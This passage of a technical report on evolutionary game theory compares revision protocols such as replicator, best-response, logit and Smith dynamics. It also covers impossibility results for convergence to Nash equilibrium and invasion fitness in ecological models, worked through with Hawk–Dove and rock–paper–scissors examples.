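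Other forms of imitation give the same equation. Suppose agents look only at their own payoff πᵢ and copy a random agent at a rate K − πᵢ, so those who earn less copy more often. With K = 2, Doves turn Hawk at a total rate of 0.9 × 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.099, and Hawks turn Dove at 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.036. The difference is again 0.063, although many agents are now switching to the worse strategy. The equation gives the net movement between strategies but not the total amount of switching.

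Why would anyone imitate in proportion to the gap? Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, considered people who repeatedly choose among actions with uncertain payoffs between known limits, α and ω. Before choosing again, each person sees one other person's action and latest payoff. They remember nothing from earlier rounds and do not know how likely each payoff is. Schlag looked for rules that never lower a person's expected payoff from one round to the next, whatever those probabilities are.

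He proved that under any such rule people change actions only by imitation, because an action they have not just observed might be the worst one. When two people observe each other, the difference between their chances of switching must also be proportional to the difference between their payoffs. Several rules raise expected payoffs as fast as this condition allows, but only one of them never leads people to copy someone who did worse. Under that rule, a person with payoff u who observes a higher payoff v switches with probability (v − u)/(ω − α).

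In a large population that follows this rule, the shares stay close to a discrete version of the replicator equation for any fixed number of rounds. Payoffs in a Hawk–Dove contest range from −6 to 2, so the probability of copying is the payoff gap divided by 8, and the share of Hawks changes by an eighth of the replicator rate per round. The expected gain from switching is calculated as if everyone else carries on as before, so the average payoff still falls in the prisoner's dilemma, as seen earlier.

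### Copying whoever did better

A simpler rule is to copy the observed agent whenever it has the higher payoff, however small the gap. If agents compare expected payoffs, strategy i's share grows at a rate equal to the share of the population earning less than πᵢ minus the share earning more. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that a strategy then spreads if it earns more than the median, whereas under the replicator equation it has to earn more than the mean. Suppose 30 per cent of a population earn 0, 30 per cent earn 4 and 40 per cent earn 5. The mean is 3.2, so the strategy that earns 4 spreads under the replicator equation. Under the copying rule it shrinks, because more agents earn 5 than earn 0.

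The rule can do worse when agents see only the result of a single encounter. In Schlag's counterexample, agents choose between a safe action and a gamble. Suppose the safe action always pays 3, and the gamble pays 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 4. When users of the two actions observe each other, the safe action has the better result 60 per cent of the time, so the population ends up choosing it. Under proportional imitation, a safe player switches with probability 0.4 × 7/10 = 0.28 and a gambler with probability 0.6 × 3/10 = 0.18, so the gamble spreads.

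The same problem affects Hawk–Dove. A Hawk gets 2 from a contest unless it is injured, and it has a probability h/2 of meeting another Hawk and being injured. Its latest result is therefore better than a Dove's with probability 1 − h/2 and worse with probability h/2. If agents copy whoever had the better result, the share of Hawks changes at the rate

h(1 − h)[(1 − h/2) − h/2] = h(1 − h)².

This is positive whenever both types are present, so Hawks take over completely, and everyone then earns −2 on average. A Hawk that loses 6 is no more likely to switch than one that loses 1.

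### Best response

In the best-response dynamic, which Gilboa and Matsui introduced in 1991, agents revise at a rate of one per unit of time and choose whichever strategy currently has the highest payoff. If that strategy is unique, its inflow is 1 and the outflow from every strategy equals its share, so

dx/dt = BR(x) − x,

where BR(x) is the best reply to the current state. The population moves in a straight line towards the state in which everyone uses that reply, until another strategy becomes the best.

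With 10 per cent Hawks, every reviser chooses Hawk, and the share of Hawks initially rises at a rate of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 per unit of time. It reaches one third after 0.3 units of time and stays there, because any further increase would make Dove the best reply. Under the replicator equation, the share gets ever closer to one third without reaching it.

Agents need to know the payoff of every strategy, and a slight error can change their choice. For example, every reviser chooses Hawk when 33 per cent of the population are Hawks, but Dove when 34 per cent are. The equation may also have several solutions from the same starting point. In the coordination game, a population at the mixed equilibrium can stay there or leave for either pure equilibrium, immediately or after a delay.

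Agents who do not know the payoffs could try each strategy once and adopt the one with the best result. *Mean Dynamics*, a textbook chapter on simulating such models, treats this as a separate rule with its own equation. In Hawk–Dove, a trial of Hawk gives a better result than a trial of Dove with probability 1 − h/2, so the equation is

dh/dt = 1 − h/2 − h,

and the share of Hawks settles at two thirds instead of one third. Hawks then earn −2/3 and Doves 1/3, but a single trial still favours Hawk two times in three. How agents estimate payoffs can therefore matter as much as how they choose between them.

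### Logit choice

Logit choice replaces the sudden jump between best replies with a gradual change in probabilities:

ρᵢⱼ = exp(πⱼ/η) / Σₖ exp(πₖ/η).

The noise parameter η is measured in the same units as payoffs. When η is close to zero, agents almost always choose the best reply, and when it is very large they choose almost at random. The same formula arises if agents add an independent random error to each payoff, drawn from the bell-shaped double exponential distribution, and choose the strategy with the highest total.

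Because the probabilities do not depend on the agent's current strategy, the mean dynamic is again a target minus the current share:

dxᵢ/dt = exp(πᵢ/η) / Σₖ exp(πₖ/η) − xᵢ.

With η = 0.5 and 10 per cent Hawks, a reviser chooses Hawk with probability

exp(3.2) / (exp(3.2) + exp(1.8)) ≈ 0.80,

so the share of Hawks rises at about 0.70. It comes to rest at about 40 per cent, which is not a Nash equilibrium. Hawks earn less than Doves there, but errors keep bringing agents back to Hawk. With η = 0.1, the resting share is about 35 per cent. Experimental economists call these noisy rest points quantal response equilibria.

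### Pairwise comparison

Under Smith's protocol, from a 1984 model of drivers in a road network, a reviser picks an alternative at random from a list of all strategies. If the alternative pays more than the reviser's current strategy, the reviser switches at a rate equal to the difference:

ρᵢⱼ = [πⱼ − πᵢ]₊,

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼ[πᵢ − πⱼ]₊ − xᵢ Σⱼ [πⱼ − πᵢ]₊.

This is proportional imitation without the factor xⱼ, because the agent draws a candidate strategy from a list instead of from another agent. With 10 per cent Hawks, Doves switch at the rate 0.7, and the share of Hawks rises at 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. That is ten times the rate under the replicator dynamic, because a Dove can consider becoming a Hawk without first meeting one.

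### Excess payoff

The excess payoff of a strategy is its payoff minus the population average. Brown and von Neumann proposed a dynamic in 1950 in which agents switch to strategies with above-average payoffs, at a rate equal to the excess:

ρᵢⱼ = [πⱼ − x·Ax]₊,

dxᵢ/dt = [πᵢ − x·Ax]₊ − xᵢ Σⱼ [πⱼ − x·Ax]₊,

where the last sum runs over all strategies. Nash used a discrete version in his existence proof of 1951, and the dynamic then lay forgotten for about forty years.

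With 10 per cent Hawks, the average payoff is 0.97. Hawk's excess payoff is 0.63 and Dove's is negative, so the share of Hawks rises at the rate 0.9 × 0.63 ≈ 0.57. Agents compare a candidate strategy with the average instead of with their own strategy, so they can switch to something worse. In the population whose members earn 0, 4 and 5, the average is 3.2, and an agent earning 5 switches to the strategy that earns 4 at the rate 4 − 3.2 = 0.8.

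### Comparing the protocols

The table gives the rate at which the share of Hawks rises under each protocol, first when 10 per cent of the population are Hawks and then when none are. Payoffs are expected payoffs throughout.

| Protocol | What a reviser must observe | Rise at 10% Hawks | Rise with no Hawks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proportional imitation (replicator)** | own payoff; one other agent's strategy and payoff | 0.063 | 0 |
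| **Copying the better** | the same | 0.09 | 0 |
| **Best response** | which strategy has the highest payoff | 0.9 | 1 |
| **Logit, η = 0.5** | all payoffs, with errors | about 0.70 | about 0.88 |
| **Pairwise comparison (Smith)** | own payoff; the payoff of one listed strategy | 0.63 | 1 |
| **Excess payoff** | one listed strategy's payoff; the population average | about 0.57 | 1 |

The sizes of these figures are not comparable, because the protocols do not share a unit of time. Doubling all the payoffs would double the replicator, Smith and excess-payoff figures, raise the logit figure to about 0.84, and leave the best-response figure at 0.9. The direction of change is comparable, and is the same in every row. We can also compare how the rate depends on the current shares. If Hawks fall from 10 per cent of the population to 1 per cent, the replicator rate drops from 0.063 to about 0.01,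 but the Smith rate rises from 0.63 to 0.96.

The last column of the table shows the main division, which Sandholm describes as imitative versus evaluative protocols. Under imitation, agents cannot copy a strategy that nobody uses, so a population of Doves stays all Doves. Under the other protocols, agents evaluate strategies directly, and Hawks appear as soon as a Dove works out that fighting would give it a payoff of 2 instead of 1.

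Imitators can therefore come to rest at states that are not Nash equilibria, and the population leaves them slowly even after newcomers disturb it. Under the replicator equation, the share of Hawks takes about 7.4 units of time to grow from one in 10,000 to 10 per cent. Under the Smith dynamic, it reaches 10 per cent in 0.13 units, even starting from zero. Agents who mostly imitate but sometimes consider unused strategies cannot get stuck at such states, so these rest points come from relying on imitation alone.

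### What agents need to know

Direct evaluation avoids these false rest points but requires more information. To evaluate Hawk in a population of Doves, an agent has to know Hawk's payoff without having seen anyone play Hawk. A driver may be able to look up the travel time on an empty road, but many strategies have no published payoff. Excess-payoff protocols also require the population's average payoff, which *Population games and deterministic evolutionary dynamics* describes as hard to obtain unless a planner announces it.

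This matters for Nash's mass-action interpretation, which relies on participants who learn from experience. Sandholm asks whether any protocol has rest points that are exactly the Nash equilibria without making unrealistic demands on the agents. Best response, excess payoff and pairwise comparison all meet the first condition. But best response requires agents to change their behaviour sharply at exact thresholds, and excess payoff requires them to know the population's average payoff. Under pairwise comparison, agents need to know only two payoffs, and small changes in those payoffs produce only small changes in behaviour. Sandholm therefore considers it the best support for Nash equilibrium among these protocols, although it does not guarantee that a population will reach an equilibrium.

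Under all of these protocols, agents respond only to current payoffs or to one recent result, with no memory of earlier ones. An agent who just switched is as likely to reconsider as one who has used the same strategy for years. Agents who averaged their results over many encounters could tell whether a strategy does well on average or was just lucky, but their state would then include their past results as well as their strategies, so the strategy shares alone would no longer determine what happens next.

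### When a finite population follows the equation

The mean dynamic describes expected changes, but real agents revise their strategies at random times and often choose at random. *Mean Dynamics* gives three conditions under which the mean dynamic is a good approximation: the time span is finite, the population is large, and each agent has a low probability of revising in a given period.

Random differences between agents average out in a large population. If agents follow best response and 10 per cent are Hawks, then over a tenth of a unit of time about 9 Doves in a population of 100 switch to Hawk, give or take 3. In a population of 10,000, about 860 switch, give or take 28, so the typical error in the share of Hawks falls from 3 percentage points to 0.3. In 1970 Thomas Kurtz proved a general result for protocols whose rates vary smoothly with the shares. Over any fixed length of time,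 the probability that the population stays within a given margin of the differential equation's solution approaches one as the population grows. Best response needs a separate theorem because its switching rates jump when the best strategy changes.

A low probability of revision keeps agents from all reacting to the same situation at once. If everyone in the Hawk–Dove population chose a best response simultaneously, all would become Hawks, then all would become Doves in the next period, and they would alternate forever, however large the population. Under the differential equation, the share of Hawks instead rises smoothly to one third.

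Over unlimited time, the approximation can fail even in a large population. If every switch has some positive probability, as under logit choice, the population eventually visits every state, including those far from the rest point. Protocols with the same mean dynamic can also have different long-run outcomes. Suppose 900 agents play Hawk–Dove and compare expected payoffs. Under proportional imitation, starting from a mixture, they reach 300 Hawks and stop switching, because the payoffs are then equal. If each agent instead looks only at its own payoff and copies others at the rate 2 − πᵢ, switching continues in both directions at 300 Hawks. One type must eventually disappear by chance, and imitation cannot bring it back. The expected wait grows exponentially with population size, so this could happen fairly soon among ten agents but doesn't matter in practice among 900.

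## Which results survive a change in how agents revise?

Every protocol in the previous section's comparison raised the share of Hawks when Hawks were rare. With three or more strategies, protocols often disagree, but most of them share one property that settles a good deal. Multiply each strategy's rate of change by its payoff and add up the products:

Σᵢ πᵢ × dxᵢ/dt.

Suppose we multiply each strategy's payoff by the rate of change of its share and add up the results. The sum is the rate at which the average payoff would rise if the strategies' payoffs stayed fixed. Sandholm says that a dynamic has positive correlation if this sum is positive whenever the shares are changing. Under the replicator equation, the sum equals the variance of payoffs in the population.

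Imitation, best response, excess payoff and pairwise comparison all have this property, but logit choice does not. When 36 per cent of the population are Hawks, Hawks earn 0.56 and Doves 0.64. Under logit choice with η = 0.5, revising agents choose Hawk 46 per cent of the time, so the share of Hawks rises even though they earn less.

### Strict equilibria

According to Hofbauer and Sigmund, a strict equilibrium is asymptotically stable under every dynamic with positive correlation. For the protocols in this report, the reason is that the common strategy earns more than any other near a strict equilibrium, so agents have a reason to switch to it and none to leave it.

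Logit choice moves the resting point slightly, and enough noise can remove it. In the earlier coordination game, everyone earns 2 if all use strategy 1 and 1 if all use strategy 2. At noise level η = 0.2, a population that starts with everyone using strategy 2 settles with less than 1 per cent using strategy 1. At η = 0.5, so many agents choose strategy 1 by mistake that it becomes the better choice, and 98 per cent end up using it.

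### Potential games

A potential game has a function of the strategy shares, called the potential, whose slope in the direction of each strategy equals that strategy's payoff. The potential therefore changes at the rate Σᵢ πᵢ × dxᵢ/dt, the sum defined above. Under positive correlation, the potential rises whenever the population is moving, so the population cannot cycle. If the dynamic rests only at Nash equilibria, as pairwise comparison does, the population must approach those equilibria.

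The games of common interest from earlier sections are potential games, and their potential is half the average payoff. Traffic is another example, where a driver's payoff is minus the travel time. Two routes affect each other only through the roads they share, so an extra driver on route A slows route B by as much as an extra driver on route B slows route A. Sandholm shows that this symmetry guarantees a potential.

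Suppose that drivers choose between a ring road, which always takes 40 minutes, and a short road, which takes 60u minutes when a share u of drivers use it. The potential is

−40(1 − u) − 30u².

The potential need not measure how well the population is doing. If one third of drivers start on the short road, it takes 20 minutes. Others then switch to it until two thirds of drivers use it and both roads take 40 minutes. The potential rises from −30 to −26.7, but the average journey lengthens from 33 minutes to 40.

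Agents still converge to an equilibrium here, but the way they revise can change which one they reach. Suppose that in a coordination game, two agents who both use strategy 1, 2 or 3 earn 1, 2 or 3 each, respectively, and mismatched pairs earn nothing. If the shares start at 49.5, 30.5 and 20 per cent, the strategies' payoffs are 0.495, 0.61 and 0.60. Strategy 2 keeps its lead and takes over under the replicator equation and under best response. Under Smith's pairwise comparison, users of strategy 1 switch to both of the others at similar rates. Strategy 3's payoff rises more with each new user than strategy 2's does, so strategy 3 soon moves ahead and takes over, leaving everyone earning 3 instead of 2.

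### Stable games

Hawk–Dove converges for a different reason: Hawks lose their advantage as they become more common. An increase of 0.1 in their share lowers a Hawk's payoff by 0.4 and a Dove's by 0.1. Sandholm calls a game stable if switching is self-defeating in this way. Whenever some agents switch, the strategies they join must not gain on the strategies they leave. For random pairwise matching, the condition is

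z·Az ≤ 0

for every list z of changes in the shares, which must sum to zero. If the inequality is strict for every z other than zero, the game is strictly stable and has exactly one equilibrium. Any game with an ESS that uses every pure strategy is strictly stable.

Best response shows most directly why populations converge in these games. Let G be the difference between the highest available payoff and the average payoff, which is zero only at an equilibrium. If b is the current best reply, the population moves in the direction z = b − x, and

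dG/dt = −G + z·Az.

The second term is never positive in a stable game, so G shrinks at least as fast as e⁻ᵗ. In Hawk–Dove with 10 per cent Hawks, G is 0.63 and falls at a rate of 0.63 + 2.43 = 3.06.

Smith's dynamic, excess payoff dynamics and logit choice each have their own version of G. Sandholm reports that all of them converge in every stable game, though logit choice converges to its own noisy rest point. The replicator equation converges in strictly stable games if every strategy is present at the start. Positive correlation by itself is enough for convergence in potential games, but not in stable games. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that some dynamics with this property fail to converge even in strictly stable games.

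A related result applies to games in which higher choices by others make one's own higher choices more attractive. In Sandholm's example, people in a market choose how hard to search for partners, and searching is more rewarding when others search more. Under logit choice, populations playing these games approach an approximate equilibrium from almost every starting state.

### Rock–paper–scissors under other protocols

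When a loss has a payoff of −1, rock–paper–scissors is strictly stable if the payoff for a win is greater than 1, and stable but not strictly if it is exactly 1. If it is less than 1, switching reinforces itself. The table compares the outcomes when all three strategies are present at the start in unequal shares.

| Payoff for a win | Replicator | Best response | Smith and excess payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
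| **2** | spirals in to equal shares | reaches equal shares in finite time | approaches equal shares |
| **1** | follows a closed loop | approaches equal shares | approaches equal shares |
| **0.55** | spirals out, with ever longer stays near pure states | approaches a triangle | approaches a closed cycle |

Equal shares are unstable under all the protocols when the payoff for a win is 0.55. Hofbauer and Sigmund explain that agents earn −0.15 on average at equal shares but 0 in a population using only one strategy, so the population does better on the way round the cycle than at the equilibrium. Where the population goes instead depends on the protocol.

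Under best response, the highest of the three payoffs tends to 0. Each strategy earns 0 against itself, so as agents switch to the best reply, that reply's payoff moves exponentially towards 0. When another strategy becomes the best reply, the two payoffs are equal, so the highest payoff does not jump. The states where the highest payoff is 0 form the Shapley triangle, which surrounds the equilibrium.

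At each corner, the three shares are about 54, 30 and 16 per cent. Suppose Paper has 54 per cent, Rock 30 and Scissors 16. Scissors is now the best reply, and agents switch to it until Scissors has 54 per cent, Paper 30 and Rock 16. This takes ln(1/0.55) ≈ 0.6 units of time, so each full circuit lasts the same time, about 1.8 units. No strategy falls below 16 per cent, whereas under the replicator equation the rare strategies approach extinction.

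Random errors can make equal shares stable again. Under logit choice, a linear approximation near the equilibrium shows that small disturbances die out if the noise level η is above 0.075. Someone who observed steady equal shares therefore couldn't tell whether a win added more to an agent's payoff than a loss subtracted, or whether the agents were making many mistakes.

### A dominated strategy that survives

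A strategy is strictly dominated if another strategy earns more than it in every population state. The replicator equation eliminates such a strategy if all strategies are present at the start. By the quotient rule, the dominated strategy's share shrinks exponentially relative to that of the strategy that dominates it. The best-response dynamic also eliminates dominated strategies, because revising agents never choose them.

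Hofbauer and Sandholm (2010) showed in *Survival of Dominated Strategies under Evolutionary Dynamics* that these protocols are exceptions. They began with Smith's dynamic and the excess-payoff dynamic and built a counterexample in three steps.

1. Start with rock–paper–scissors in which a loss costs more than a win pays. The population cycles around equal shares without settling.
2. Add a strategy called Twin, which earns exactly the same as Scissors in every situation. Agents join the two at equal rates, and each user of Scissors is as likely to leave as each user of Twin. The more common of the two therefore loses more users, and their shares become equal. The cycle goes round the states where Scissors and Twin together have one third, so at some point in every circuit their combined share is above one third and Twin's is above one sixth.
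3. Subtract a small amount d from all of Twin's payoffs. Scissors now strictly dominates Twin. But a small change in payoffs changes the dynamic only slightly, so the cycle survives close to its old position, and Twin's share still exceeds one sixth again and again.

To see how agents keep returning to Twin, suppose that a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −2 and d is 0.1. If 10 per cent of the population use Rock, 60 per cent Paper, 29 per cent Scissors and 1 per cent Twin, the payoffs are −0.9, −0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Twin is slightly worse than Scissors but much better than Rock or Paper. Under Smith's dynamic, Rock and Paper users compare their own strategy with Twin, so Twin's share rises at about 0.60, nearly as fast as the 0.67 for Scissors. Under the replicator equation, it rises at only 0.006, because agents rarely meet a Twin user to copy.

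Twin can survive with a substantial disadvantage. Hofbauer and Sandholm computed the cycles numerically for these payoffs and found the largest values of d at which Twin still regularly reached a given share of the population:

| Share that Twin regularly reaches | Excess payoff | Smith |
|---|---|---|
| **10 per cent** | d = 0.14 | d = 0.31 |
| **5 per cent** | d = 0.19 | d = 0.47 |
| **1 per cent** | d = 0.22 | d = 0.66 |

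Twin does better under Smith's dynamic because agents compare its payoff with their own, which may be very low, instead of with the population average.

Hofbauer and Sandholm then proved a result that does not depend on a particular formula. It applies to any dynamic that meets four conditions:

- The rates of change vary smoothly enough with payoffs and shares that small changes never cause jumps.
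- The dynamic has positive correlation.
- The population rests only at Nash equilibria.
- If an unused strategy is a best reply at a state that is not an equilibrium, some agents adopt it.

For every such dynamic, there is a game in which a strictly dominated strategy keeps its share above some fixed positive level from most starting points. The proof needs a single game that makes all these dynamics cycle, so Hofbauer and Sandholm designed the hypnodisk game, which has three strategies. Common strategies have higher payoffs when the shares are nearly equal, which pushes the population outwards, while rare strategies have higher payoffs when the shares are far from equal, which pushes it back. In the ring between these regions, the direction of the incentives turns gradually from outward to inward, so the ring contains no equilibrium and the population circulates there forever. An inferior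 twin added to this game then survives, as before.

The payoffs in the hypnodisk game are not linear in the population shares, so random pairwise matching cannot produce them. Hofbauer and Sandholm do not consider this a serious weakness, because travel times in traffic models are also nonlinear and their first three-step example uses ordinary matching.

The theorem does not apply to the replicator equation, because imitators ignore unused strategies, or to best response, because its switching rates jump. But a slight change to either rule can let a dominated strategy survive. If agents follow the replicator protocol with weight 0.9 and Smith's with weight 0.1, a dominated twin can survive in a game where the payoff is 1 for a win and −1.1 for a loss. Under logit choice with very little noise, which approximates best response, a twin that is only barely inferior repeatedly reaches almost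 two sevenths of the population.

*Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* shows that dominated strategies can persist even under pure imitation, if agents imitate in plausible ways that favour rare or common strategies. Strategies dominated only by a mixture pose a different problem. Suppose that two strategies alternate, one earning 4 while the other earns 0, and a third always earns 1.9. An equal mixture of the first two earns 2 and dominates the third. But if growth depends on the square root of payoff, the third strategy's term is √1.9 ≈ 1.38, while the other two average (2 + 0)/2 = 1, so the third gains on them. Hofbauer and Weibull (1996), in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, showed that selection reliably eliminates such strategies only if growth does not penalise variable payoffs in this way.

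Hofbauer and Sandholm agree that nobody would keep using a strategy they knew to be dominated, but they argue that people in a large game may not know enough about the payoffs to recognize one. Dominated strategies survive only if the population keeps moving. If a path converges under a dynamic that meets the four conditions, its limit is a Nash equilibrium, where nobody uses a dominated strategy. Dominated strategies therefore die out in potential games, where these dynamics always converge.

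### Can any dynamic always find an equilibrium?

Perhaps a better protocol would converge in every game. Hofbauer and Sigmund report a theorem by Hofbauer and Jeroen Swinkels that rules this out for dynamics with positive correlation that vary continuously with the payoffs. In Hofbauer and Sandholm's version of the example, there are four strategies and a small number ε:

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | against 4 |
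|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strategy 1** | 0 | 0 | −1 | ε |
| **Strategy 2** | ε | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| **Strategy 3** | −1 | ε | 0 | 0 |
| **Strategy 4** | 0 | −1 | ε | 0 |

When ε is 0, this is a potential game with potential −(x₁x₃ + x₂x₄). The potential is highest, at 0, when the population uses only one strategy or two neighbouring ones, such as 1 and 2 or 4 and 1. These states form a closed circuit, and most paths lead to it. If ε is slightly above 0, the dynamic changes only slightly, so most paths still lead close to the circuit. But the states on the circuit are no longer equilibria, because strategy 2 now beats strategy 1, strategy 3 beats 2, and so on. The only remaining equilibrium has all four strategies at one quarter, far from where most paths lead.

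The economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell replaced the condition on payoffs with one on information. They call a dynamic uncoupled if each player's adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoffs. For example, a seller may react to what buyers do but not to the buyers' payoffs. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003), they proved that no uncoupled dynamic is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium, even if the game has only one. The condition matters when players have different roles. In a single population playing a symmetric game, everyone has the same payoff matrix, so an agent who knows its own payoffs knows everyone's.

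In *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues dropped both conditions. They allowed any rule in which the current state alone determines the next one and nearby states lead to nearby states. The rule may use every agent's payoffs or ignore payoffs entirely. They proved that in at least one game, no such rule converges to the Nash equilibria under a demanding definition of convergence.

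That sense depends on chain recurrence. A state is chain recurrent if the population can leave it and return with the help of arbitrarily small nudges. Milionis and colleagues require the chain recurrent states to be exactly the Nash equilibria. This excludes both cycles and paths that the slightest disturbance would turn into cycles.

In one game with two players and three strategies each, the equilibria form a closed loop. The loop has a hole and the space of all possible states doesn't, so no continuous motion can gather the whole space onto the loop, just as nobody can shrink a drumhead onto its rim without tearing it. Under any revision rule, therefore, some states either never approach the equilibria or lie on a path that small nudges can turn into a cycle.

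Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that a very simple rule can reach an equilibrium from every start in every game: choose one equilibrium in advance and move straight towards it. In the game with the loop, this rule violates only the stricter requirement. If the population also rests at the other equilibria, small nudges can move it along the loop, off the loop and through the middle to the chosen equilibrium, and then round the loop again.

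The loop is also exceptional because it depends on exact ties between payoffs, which almost any change to the payoffs would break. Milionis and colleagues show that in games without such ties, moving straight to one equilibrium meets even their strict requirement, provided that the population slows down and stops at any equilibrium. However, the impossibility result still holds for approximate equilibria, at which no player can gain more than a small amount (the tolerance) by switching. If the payoffs of the loop game change slightly, its exact equilibria shrink to isolated points, but the approximate equilibria still form a ring. The result therefore covers a range of games, and holds for tolerances of up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

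Moving straight to an equilibrium is hardly a model of learning, because someone has to find the equilibrium first. Biggar and colleagues therefore ask whether a rule can always converge if players must be able to compute each step quickly. The straight-line rule meets this condition only if equilibria are easy to find. A single step shows the direction of the equilibrium, and a computer can quickly find any equilibrium on a given line, so computing one step quickly would be enough to solve the game quickly. Nobody knows a fast method for solving all games, and computer scientists doubt that one exists.

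Biggar and colleagues conjecture that the same obstacle applies to every rule that always converges. They prove this for two families of rules, and prove a similar result for rules with an easily computed measure of progress. Each result relies on a standard assumption about which problems are computationally hard. The conjecture remains open, partly because a rule whose steps are each quick to compute might still need an extremely large number of them.

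All these theorems concern deterministic rules. In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (2006), Hart and Mas-Colell studied uncoupled rules with random choices, and Milionis and colleagues note that one of these converges to approximate equilibria with near certainty. Convergence can be easier still in games with many players. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) covers games without ties in which the number of players is large relative to the number of actions each has. Among such games with a pure equilibrium, one simple rule reaches a pure equilibrium with probability 1 in all but an exponentially small fraction.

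## How is the success of a rare mutant measured when the population has its own ecology?

The replicator equation holds in a crowded population only if crowding harms all types equally. In *Frequency dependence 3.0*, Metz and Geritz (2016) compare this to an environment that kills indiscriminately as the population grows, but most real environments harm some types more than others.

Suppose that each resident gives birth at a rate of 3 per year and dies at a rate of 1, plus 0.02 for every other resident. The population grows until 2 − 0.02N = 0, which happens at N = 100. A mutant has a lower birth rate, 2.5, but each resident adds only 0.01 to its death rate. In an empty habitat, the mutant grows at a rate of 1.5 and the resident at 2. Among 100 residents, the mutant grows at 2.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5 while the resident population stays constant. The resident grows faster when the population is below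 50 and the mutant grows faster when it is above 50, so no fixed payoff can describe the difference between them. Food supply, age and weather cause similar problems.

### Invasion fitness

Metz, Nisbet and Geritz (1992), in *How Should We Define ‘Fitness’ for General Ecological Scenarios?*, proposed a measure that works in all these cases. Biologists now call it invasion fitness: the long-run exponential growth rate of a rare mutant in the environment that the resident has created. The environment includes everything outside an individual that affects its births and deaths, such as food, predators, weather and the residents themselves. If N(t) is the number of mutants at time t, the invasion fitness of mutant q among residents p is

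s(q, p) = the limit of [ln N(T) − ln N(0)]/T as T becomes very large.

A rare mutant has no noticeable effect on the environment, so doubling the number of mutants doubles their births and deaths. In a sexual species, rare mutants mate only with residents. *A demographic model for sex ratio evolution* uses this assumption to calculate how a gene for a different sex ratio would spread.

Rare mutants can meet one another often if offspring stay close to their parents. Van Cleve (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, describes how to handle this by counting groups with one mutant, two mutants and so on, instead of individuals. If all group members are of the same age and kind, the mutant's growth factor per generation is 1 − c + rb. Here c is how many surviving offspring the helper loses through a helpful act, b is how many the rest of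 the group gains, and r is the chance that a groupmate of a mutant is also a mutant. An act with c = 0.01 and b = 0.03 therefore spreads if r is above one third.

**The resident population has settled.** Its numbers may stay constant, cycle or fluctuate chaotically, as long as there is no lasting trend. Mutations must be rare enough for the population to settle before the next one arrives. Bovier and Kraut (2026), in *Stochastic individual-based models*, quote Metz as admitting that this is seldom true in reality, though he considers the results fair approximations in many cases.

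The growth rate is a long-run average, because a mutant's numbers may rise and fall for reasons that have little to do with its prospects, such as a good summer or a wave of births. Metz and colleagues rely on a theorem that, under very general conditions, this average converges to a single value that does not depend on the ages or locations of the first mutants.

### Why the resident's own value is zero

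A resident population that has settled neither dies out nor grows without limit, so its long-run growth rate is zero. In the example above, the mutant's invasion fitness is 0.5 among residents. If the mutant takes over and settles at a new population size, its growth rate there is also zero. Each successful mutant changes the environment in which the next one grows. Metz and colleagues therefore say that evolution does not maximise fitness in any general sense.

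In a matrix game, suppose that crowding lowers everyone's background rate b until the residents stop growing, so that b + p·Ap = 0. A rare mutant meets only residents and grows at the rate

b + q·Ap = q·Ap − p·Ap.

The first ESS condition, q·Ap ≤ p·Ap for every q, holds exactly when no mutant has positive invasion fitness. The advantages g₁ and g₂ that decided the outcome of two-strategy games are also invasion fitnesses.

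Invasion fitness leaves out meetings between mutants, so it has no counterpart to the second ESS condition. Every mutant at the Hawk–Dove equilibrium so has an invasion fitness of exactly zero, although selection acts against all of them once they are present in any numbers. Van Cleve therefore equates resistance to invasion with a strict ESS, one that meets the first condition without ties.

### One type in a constant environment

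When all individuals of a type are alike and the residents' numbers are constant, invasion fitness is just the mutant's birth rate minus its death rate. In Bovier and Kraut's model of competition,

s(q, p) = b(q) − d(q) − c(q, p)n(p),

where b and d are the birth and death rates without competition, c(q, p) is the harm that each resident does to a mutant, and n(p) is the size of the resident population. The example of 100 residents used this formula.

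Residents can affect a mutant through the food supply rather than by competing with it directly. They eat the food down to the level at which their births just balance their deaths. A mutant that needs less food to balance its own births and deaths has more births than deaths at that level, so it can invade. Metz and colleagues note that this holds for any stable population limited by a single food source, provided that more food means more offspring over a lifetime. The rule can fail when something else also limits the population. In *Defense–competition trade‐offs shape prey eco‐evolutionary dynamics across environmental gradients*, a prey animal's growth depends on both the food and the predators that the residents leave it with. A mutant that feeds less efficiently can invade if it is better defended and predators are common.

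### Several stages of life

If survival and reproduction depend on age, a single birth rate and death rate are not enough. Suppose that each adult produces 2 juveniles a year, a quarter of juveniles survive to become adults the next year, and half of the adults survive each year:

- juveniles next year = 2 × adults;
- adults next year = 0.25 × juveniles + 0.5 × adults.

The numbers in these two lines form the projection matrix. A population with two juveniles for every adult reproduces itself exactly, so the residents' growth factor is 1.

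Now consider a mutant whose adults produce 2.4 juveniles but survive with probability 0.45. Its juveniles face the same crowding as the residents' juveniles, so a quarter of them survive. A single newborn mutant leaves an expected 0.25 individuals after one year and 0.71 after two, and neither figure shows whether the mutant can invade. After several years, however, the ratio of juveniles to adults settles down, and both groups then multiply by the same factor, λ, every year. With A adults there must be 2.4A/λ juveniles, and the second line becomes

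λA = 0.25 × 2.4A/λ + 0.45A, or λ² = 0.45λ + 0.6.

The positive solution, λ ≈ 1.032, is the dominant eigenvalue of the mutant's projection matrix. Its logarithm, about 0.031 per year, is the invasion fitness, and because this is positive, the mutant can invade.

A computer can do the same calculation for any number of stages. *An eco‐evolutionary feedback loop between population dynamics and fighter expression* applies it to a species in which some individuals develop into fighters that can kill others. The mutant's trait value replaces the resident's in the matrix, while everything else stays as the residents have set it.

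### When counting lifetime offspring is enough

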